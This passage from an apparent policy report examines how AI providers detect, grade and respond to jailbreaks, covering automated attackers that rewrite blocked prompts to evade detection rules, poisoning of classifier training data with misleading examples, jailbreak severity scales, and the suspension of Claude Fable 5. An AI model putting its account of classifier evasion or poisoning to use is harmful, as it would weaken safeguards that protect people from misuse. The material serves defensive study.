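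In a laboratory test, Liang and colleagues let an automated attacker read the four new detection rules and gave it up to five tries to rewrite each of 113 attacks that the rules had blocked. It got 38 of them past the rules. Another 50 contained text that it couldn't change without giving up its goal. Excluding those, it succeeded with 38 of 63 attacks, or 60%.

One more update blocked all 38 rewritten attacks, but it raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. That increase would add 800,000 refusals a day to the 50 million conversations above. The researchers consider it small, which may be reasonable for an agent that reads a limited number of documents, but it would be far too large for a public chatbot. They also tested the second update on the same attacks it had learned from and didn't give the attacker another turn, so they don't show that the defender would win over more rounds.

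The attacker could read the rules, which is an unusual advantage because providers keep their classifiers secret. But a real attacker can make more than five attempts and doesn't have to start with a jailbreak that works well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. If a technique still works occasionally after a fix, it could give an attacker a similar starting point.

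Some evidence suggests that fixes still help against human attackers. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 563,349 attacks from an online game in which players wrote instructions for a language model to guard their accounts and tried to trick the models guarding other accounts. Players could read every attack on their own accounts. Among those who returned within a week of a successful attack on their account, 78% had changed their defence. Similar attacks then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against them, relative to other players. The attackers could adapt throughout, but most accounts relied on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and the defences were only written instructions.

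The game also suggests that a provider should be careful about publishing a jailbreak it has fixed. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that they hadn't received. The researchers suggest that security tools could describe a technique without giving its full text. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without permission. However, other researchers then can't check whether the fix works.

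A provider can also make it harder for attackers to learn from a fix by not telling users when a safeguard has intervened. Anthropic initially did this with its safeguards on developing advanced language models, which made Fable 5 less helpful without notice. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes how Anthropic made these interventions visible after an outcry. Visible blocks help an attacker find the limits of a classifier, but hidden ones may lead an innocent user to unknowingly rely on a deliberately worse answer.

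These experiments show that attackers can use feedback to get around a fix, and that people reuse attacks that had worked against them. It is plausible, but still conjecture, that real attackers study providers' fixes and return with better catastrophic jailbreaks. If they do, any provider that keeps records will have traces of their attempts. The provider knows which exploit it has just blocked, so it can watch for people who keep modifying that exploit and check whether an attempt succeeds after earlier ones failed.

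### Misleading examples

Rapid response also lets outsiders influence a classifier's training data, because the examples come from people who attack the model. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in laboratory tests that a small number of misleading examples could make an updated classifier flag harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. One defence they tried, a filter, missed about a tenth of the misleading examples. Writing the variants with a model trained to resist manipulation worked better and cut false positives from 98% to zero in the one subject they tested, though they warn that an attacker who adapted to this defence might get past it. It is unknown whether anyone has exploited this weakness against a provider's live system.

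A provider that automatically learns from everything it flags would be most exposed. For this reason, Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat, even though this slows every update. Liang and colleagues likewise require an expert to review any rule or example that a user of their system wants to share with others.

The usual check on the overall refusal rate may miss a harmful update. An update could make a classifier refuse many questions in one field, as in the earlier example of the biologists, while barely raising the overall rate, so the provider would have to compare refusals subject by subject. An update could also teach the classifier to miss certain jailbreaks. This is harder to detect because the refusal rate may not change at all, so the provider also needs to test each update on known jailbreaks that were not used in training.

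## Judging severity, restricting access and warning others

A provider that has confirmed a jailbreak has to decide how urgent it is. A catastrophic jailbreak may justify restricting access and warning others while the provider trains a better classifier, but these measures would do more damage than a minor jailbreak. When the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, companies and governments had no common standard for distinguishing catastrophic jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

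### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026, and the Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both score a jailbreak on four factors. The Forum's column in the table is based on the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| | Anthropic's draft scale | Forum's framework 1.0 |
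|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 for no gain; 4 for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 0 for no gain; 3 if the model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works for | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
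| Ease of weaponization or deployment: how little effort an attack takes | Higher the less skill with language models the attacker needs | 0 if an expert has to steer the model; 3 if a novice can start an automated attack |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public | 0 if the search takes a lot of money, special access or infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |
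| Result | A level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A rating from low to critical |

The Forum may still change its version. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises companies not to rely on the ratings in the meantime.

Both scales add up scores but give capability gain a special role, because a sum alone could be high even for a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing. Suppose a prompt posted on a public website works on the first try and for many kinds of attack, but the model's answers contain only what any tutorial explains. The prompt would score 3 on three of the Forum's factors, for a total of 9 out of 12. Under Anthropic's draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0. In the Forum's framework, capability gain acts as both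 a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

The Forum expects companies to still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless the attack is better than those already for sale.

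The two ends of the Forum's capability scale use different comparisons. At the bottom, reviewers compare the jailbroken model with everything else an attacker could use, and at the top, with the same model without safeguards. If a weak model's safeguards fail completely, it fits both ends of the scale. It should presumably score zero, because the attacker gains nothing that he couldn't get elsewhere.

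On Anthropic's scale, each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level that the scores produce, for example if the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one, but they can't lower it. This makes it harder for a company to play down a jailbreak of its own model after scoring it. But the scores themselves still depend on judgement, especially the score for capability gain, which matters most.

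### Why a grade can fall

A jailbreak's grade can fall even if the model's behaviour stays the same. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that finds the flaw counts as severe in December 2021 but is graded CJS-0 today, because other tools can now find it too.

A provider should therefore date each grade, record the tools it used for comparison, and regrade the jailbreak when those tools improve. A jailbreak that was critical in spring may be minor by autumn if a widely available model can by then give the same help.

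The grade also falls if a rival's poorly safeguarded model has caught up. A low grade therefore means that fixing this jailbreak would make little difference, but attacks of this kind may still be likely.

### What a trace can contribute to the grade

Traces are most useful for judging how quickly attackers could use a jailbreak. To score ease of weaponization, a reviewer can count the attempts and turns that users needed. In the invented example, the man failed forty times, but the five people who copied his prompt each succeeded on the first try. Anthropic scores this factor from the point when the attacker already has the technique, so this jailbreak would score high despite the forty failures.

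The failed attempts show how much work it took to find the prompt, which helps indicate how easily others could discover it. If the same wording appears in unrelated accounts, the technique is circulating. A provider that gave a jailbreak a low score because only one trusted researcher knew it has reason to raise the score immediately when the wording appears in a stranger's account. But finding no such accounts doesn't prove that the technique is secret, because people may be using it on another company's model.

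A trace gives only a lower limit on how broadly an exploit works. If users have tried an exploit on three kinds of attack and it worked each time, it may also work on ten others that nobody has tried. The provider can find out by testing the exploit with other requests, as in the active monitoring that Piet and colleagues tested.

To measure capability gain, an expert has to check that the model's answer in the trace works, for instance by running the code on an isolated computer. Someone then has to give the same task to other models and existing security tools for comparison. Anthropic also lowers the score if a jailbreak produces many outputs and only some work, because the attacker then needs an expert to choose between them. A trace may contain only the one output that a user received, so testers have to repeat the prompt many times to measure how many of the outputs work.

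A technique's grade also differs from the severity of an incident in which someone uses it. Kumari cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the technique. For example, a narrow jailbreak of a company's AI agent may do serious damage if the agent can open every customer record. The tool calls in a trace can show such damage directly, at least while the agent uses systems that the provider records.

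### Biological and chemical misuse

The two scales cover only cyber misuse. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed papers on biosafety thresholds, on reporting biological test results and on measures against biological misuse, but no scale for grading biological or chemical jailbreaks.

One existing score does include these subjects. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes a scoring system from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models. It measures how much prohibited content a model gives on topics that include chemical and biological threats, and uses the result in an overall score from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

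score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*),

where *V* is the share of AI companies affected, *M* the share of models affected, *R* the share of subjects to which users can adapt the technique, and *F* the average share of the prohibited content that the model gives. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and gets 80% of the content scores 6.95.

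The formula has no term for capability gain. Suppose a jailbreak works on one model out of ten, from one company out of five, and only for biological weapons, but the model gives all the prohibited content. Under 0DIN's rules, *R* is zero because the technique doesn't carry over to other subjects, and the score is 3.65. If that model is the only one that can give real help with a weapon, this jailbreak is far more dangerous than the one that scored 6.95. The formula suits a bounty programme meant to find techniques that affect many companies, but it can't identify a catastrophic jailbreak.

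*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes four factors for judging severity in any subject. Three resemble those in the cyber scales: how many requests the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the content is compared with what people can already get, and how many people could reproduce the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth can change quickly. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges in hours and extended it to long tasks within days. CNAS doesn't propose numerical scores or thresholds.

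A biological scale would be harder to apply than a cyber one. Testers can run attack code and see within minutes if it works, but nobody should make a pathogen to check a model's instructions, so experts have to judge the text itself. Anthropic's bounty tests provide part of a method, since they compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of an unprotected one. This comparison resembles the top of the Forum's capability scale. It doesn't show how far the answers go beyond a textbook, so an expert would have to judge that.

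### Responses short of a patch

Until a fix is ready, a provider can limit what attackers do with a jailbreak. CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity, with measures ranging from patching the jailbreak, to requiring identity checks, to withdrawing the model. It offers no evidence of how well each measure works, but published cases provide some, most of it indirect.

The mildest response is to watch the account more closely. The provider leaves it open, lowers the score that triggers an alarm and has a person read what the account sends. The user doesn't learn that he has been noticed, and he may reveal other accounts. In the virus research case, investigating one blocked request led Anthropic to a reseller platform. But watching is risky if the jailbreak still works, because the next answer may be the one the user needs. Anthropic was already blocking the dangerous exchanges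 in that case, which made it safer to take the time to investigate.

Suspending an account stops further answers only on that account. The reseller was back within days of the ban, and other operations had dozens or thousands of accounts in reserve. A ban therefore mainly delays attackers, which matters most when they need weeks of help and have trouble opening accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also predicts that attackers will try several models until they give up, get caught or find one they can jailbreak. A ban by one company may therefore just move an attacker to another company, which can't see why the attacker left the first.

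Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain and help the provider know who its users are. Anthropic blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit this use to people it can trust. There is little published evidence on how well identity checks keep attackers out. Attackers can get around them with stolen accounts and keys, and a verified name reveals little about a person's intentions. A provider could measure the value of these checks with the evasion test that Clymer and colleagues suggest.

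Restricting a model's features removes the dangerous uses while leaving the model available. Anthropic's bird flu case suggests this can work, since the classifiers limited the researcher to less capable help than he could otherwise have had. But pushing an attacker to a weaker model is useful only if that model can't give the attacker the help they need.

A provider can also restrict the whole model to selected customers. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. The model shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. DW reports that OpenAI was under pressure to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Restricting access greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, but outsiders can still get in, as the stolen key to Mythos Preview shows.

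Withdrawing a hosted model is the only response that stops every use of a jailbreak on it. Withdrawal can't take back answers that attackers already have, and it doesn't work for open-weight models. It also takes the model away from everyone who uses it for defence.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 is the main example of a model being withdrawn over a jailbreak. According to CNAS, it was the first time the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model.

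| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

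The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to shut out Americans as well. Identity checks might have allowed a partial suspension, although a hostile government could presumably have used an American account.

The two sides gave different accounts of what happened before the order. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic stated on the day of the order that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. These accounts could both be true, since officials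 could have demanded a fix by telephone without explaining much.

Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the severity. Fortune (2026) later reported that officials insisted the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, even after Anthropic told them that other models could do the same. CyberScoop adds that the government was worried about foreign adversaries, who could presumably repeat what researchers in the US had done within days. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and objected that holding every company to this standard would practically stop releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

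Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' report, which Anthropic had shared with her. In an account published by Luta Security, she describes the test as a request to review code for security problems. Some of the code contained publicly known vulnerabilities, and some contained new ones that the researchers had planted. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that defenders ask the same questions and that the government's response was out of line with the findings.

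Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. Its best evidence is that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. On the scale Anthropic published after the dispute, a technique that only does what other models can do would get CJS-0. But its published comparison covers the vulnerabilities in the report, which may have been easy to find. If the same technique also got Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model could, the capability gain would be high. To settle this, an independent tester would have to try the technique on much harder code and compare the results with those of other models.

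An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as threats to national security. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results unless officials believed the bypass would work on harder tasks than those in the report. They have not published evidence that it would.

The model's return didn't resolve the question. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence, and the new classifier's extra false alarms partly support her prediction.

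It is also unclear whether the suspension prevented any harm. If Anthropic was right about the severity, attackers could have done the same with Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. If the government was right, the suspension may have removed a real danger, but nobody has reported an attack that it stopped. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a model from everyone within hours, but that doing so is very disruptive and, when the severity is in doubt, may not prevent any harm.

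### Where the warning came from

The warning about Fable 5 came from outside researchers at Amazon, who found the bypass in deliberate tests. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Amazon alerted the government and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with officials. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its own monitoring detected the technique first.

The researchers' requests probably left traces, but it is hard to see how a detector could have picked them out, because the requests looked like the ordinary code review that the model often does for legitimate customers. Even a person who read the exchanges might have seen nothing unusual. The dispute was over whether the safeguards should have blocked such requests at all, and no one can settle that by examining traces.

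An outside report of a jailbreak can still make traces more useful. Once the provider knows the technique, it can search its records for earlier uses and find out who else had it. This takes much less work than looking for an unknown exploit, and it can reveal that a jailbreak a researcher believes to be secret is already in use. The search would have been unusually easy with Fable 5, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic was keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days.

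One case is weak evidence of how often traces provide the first warning, since a company that finds and fixes a jailbreak may never announce it. But the case does mean that a provider can't replace outside testing with monitoring.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find, as AI Frontiers argues. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where people can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. CNAS proposes adding a permanent government process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two bodies would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from different companies, judge the severity and decide what to make public.

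Such a process could have tested Anthropic's claim about weaker models before the government acted. But it would take time, and a severe jailbreak might spread while officials were testing it. Temporary measures, such as monitoring use more closely or restricting some features, could limit the risk during testing without withdrawing the model from everyone.

The Fable 5 case may also affect who reports jailbreaks and to whom. One person told Axios that the order was in practice a licensing regime, because companies would not want to defy the White House. If a report can get a product taken off the market, rivals have a reason to exaggerate jailbreaks and the company has a reason to keep quiet about them. An agreed severity scale would help with both problems if someone other than the company or its rivals does the grading.

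### Warnings between companies

A warning to other companies can stop an attacker who moves from one model to the next. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as vulnerabilities and possible attackers as threats, so in principle members can share both a technique and a warning about the people using it.

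In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which might otherwise stop rival companies from cooperating. It had also used these arrangements to develop guidance and test data for questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The update doesn't report how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or whether a warning ever led another company to block an attack, so it doesn't show that this channel is fast enough for early warning.

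Warnings need to be fast because a jailbreak that people share may work on several companies' models. In the earlier timeline, people begin to copy a jailbreak on day 7 and the provider detects it on day 8. If the provider warns other companies the same day, they can search their own traces and start training their classifiers before most people try the jailbreak. If it waits for a monthly exchange of jailbreak collections, people will probably use the jailbreak on the other companies' models before the warning arrives.

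The agreement also leaves out companies that don't belong to the Forum, so an attacker who gives up on a well-protected model can move to a company that receives no warning about him. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. The Forum has announced no later members, so xAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, appears not to belong. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers of leading models.

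Sharing a technique is easier than sharing information about people. A provider can describe an exploit without naming anyone, and other companies can test it on their own models. Payment details or network addresses would help them find the same attacker, but they may belong to a customer whose account the attacker stole. A false alarm at one company could then lock that customer out of every company that received the data.

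### Reports to governments and the police

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, separates voluntary sharing from mandatory reporting. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, while a report goes from a company to an authority within a fixed time after an incident. The Forum advises lawmakers to ensure that voluntary sharing doesn't accidentally trigger a duty to report. The advice is reasonable because a company that fears legal consequences may share less, though the Forum's members also have an interest in keeping their duties light.

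The main laws require reports only after a serious incident has happened. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For misuse, the definition covers only harm that has already happened. So a provider that finds a catastrophic jailbreak before anyone has used it to hurt people probably has no duty to report it under this law.

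New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of harm. The AI Act, too, defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

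Before any harm occurs, governments therefore depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and share its new safeguards for independent testing. A government that receives such a warning can take steps that the provider can't. For example, CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak makes it easier to attack a certain kind of system, officials help the likely targets strengthen their defences. This could reduce the harm even if the attacker already has the model's answer.

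The police can also act against a person, whereas a provider can only close his accounts. If the man in the invented example moves to another model after a ban, the new provider may not notice him, but an investigator could find out whether he has bought laboratory equipment. A referral is most valuable when a single answer gave the attacker all the help he needed, because changing the model can no longer stop him.

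But a mistaken referral can do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. At the 1% precision of the earlier example, a provider that reported every flagged conversation would report about a hundred innocent people to the police for each real attacker. Someone therefore has to read the whole history and judge both the content and the likely intent before calling the police. The Las Vegas attacker's questions would hardly have justified a referral. Even with a strong case, the provider may have only a false name and the address of a proxy server. Banning the account early would also alert the suspect, who might then destroy the evidence. It may be better to contact the police first and block only the dangerous answers until they reply.
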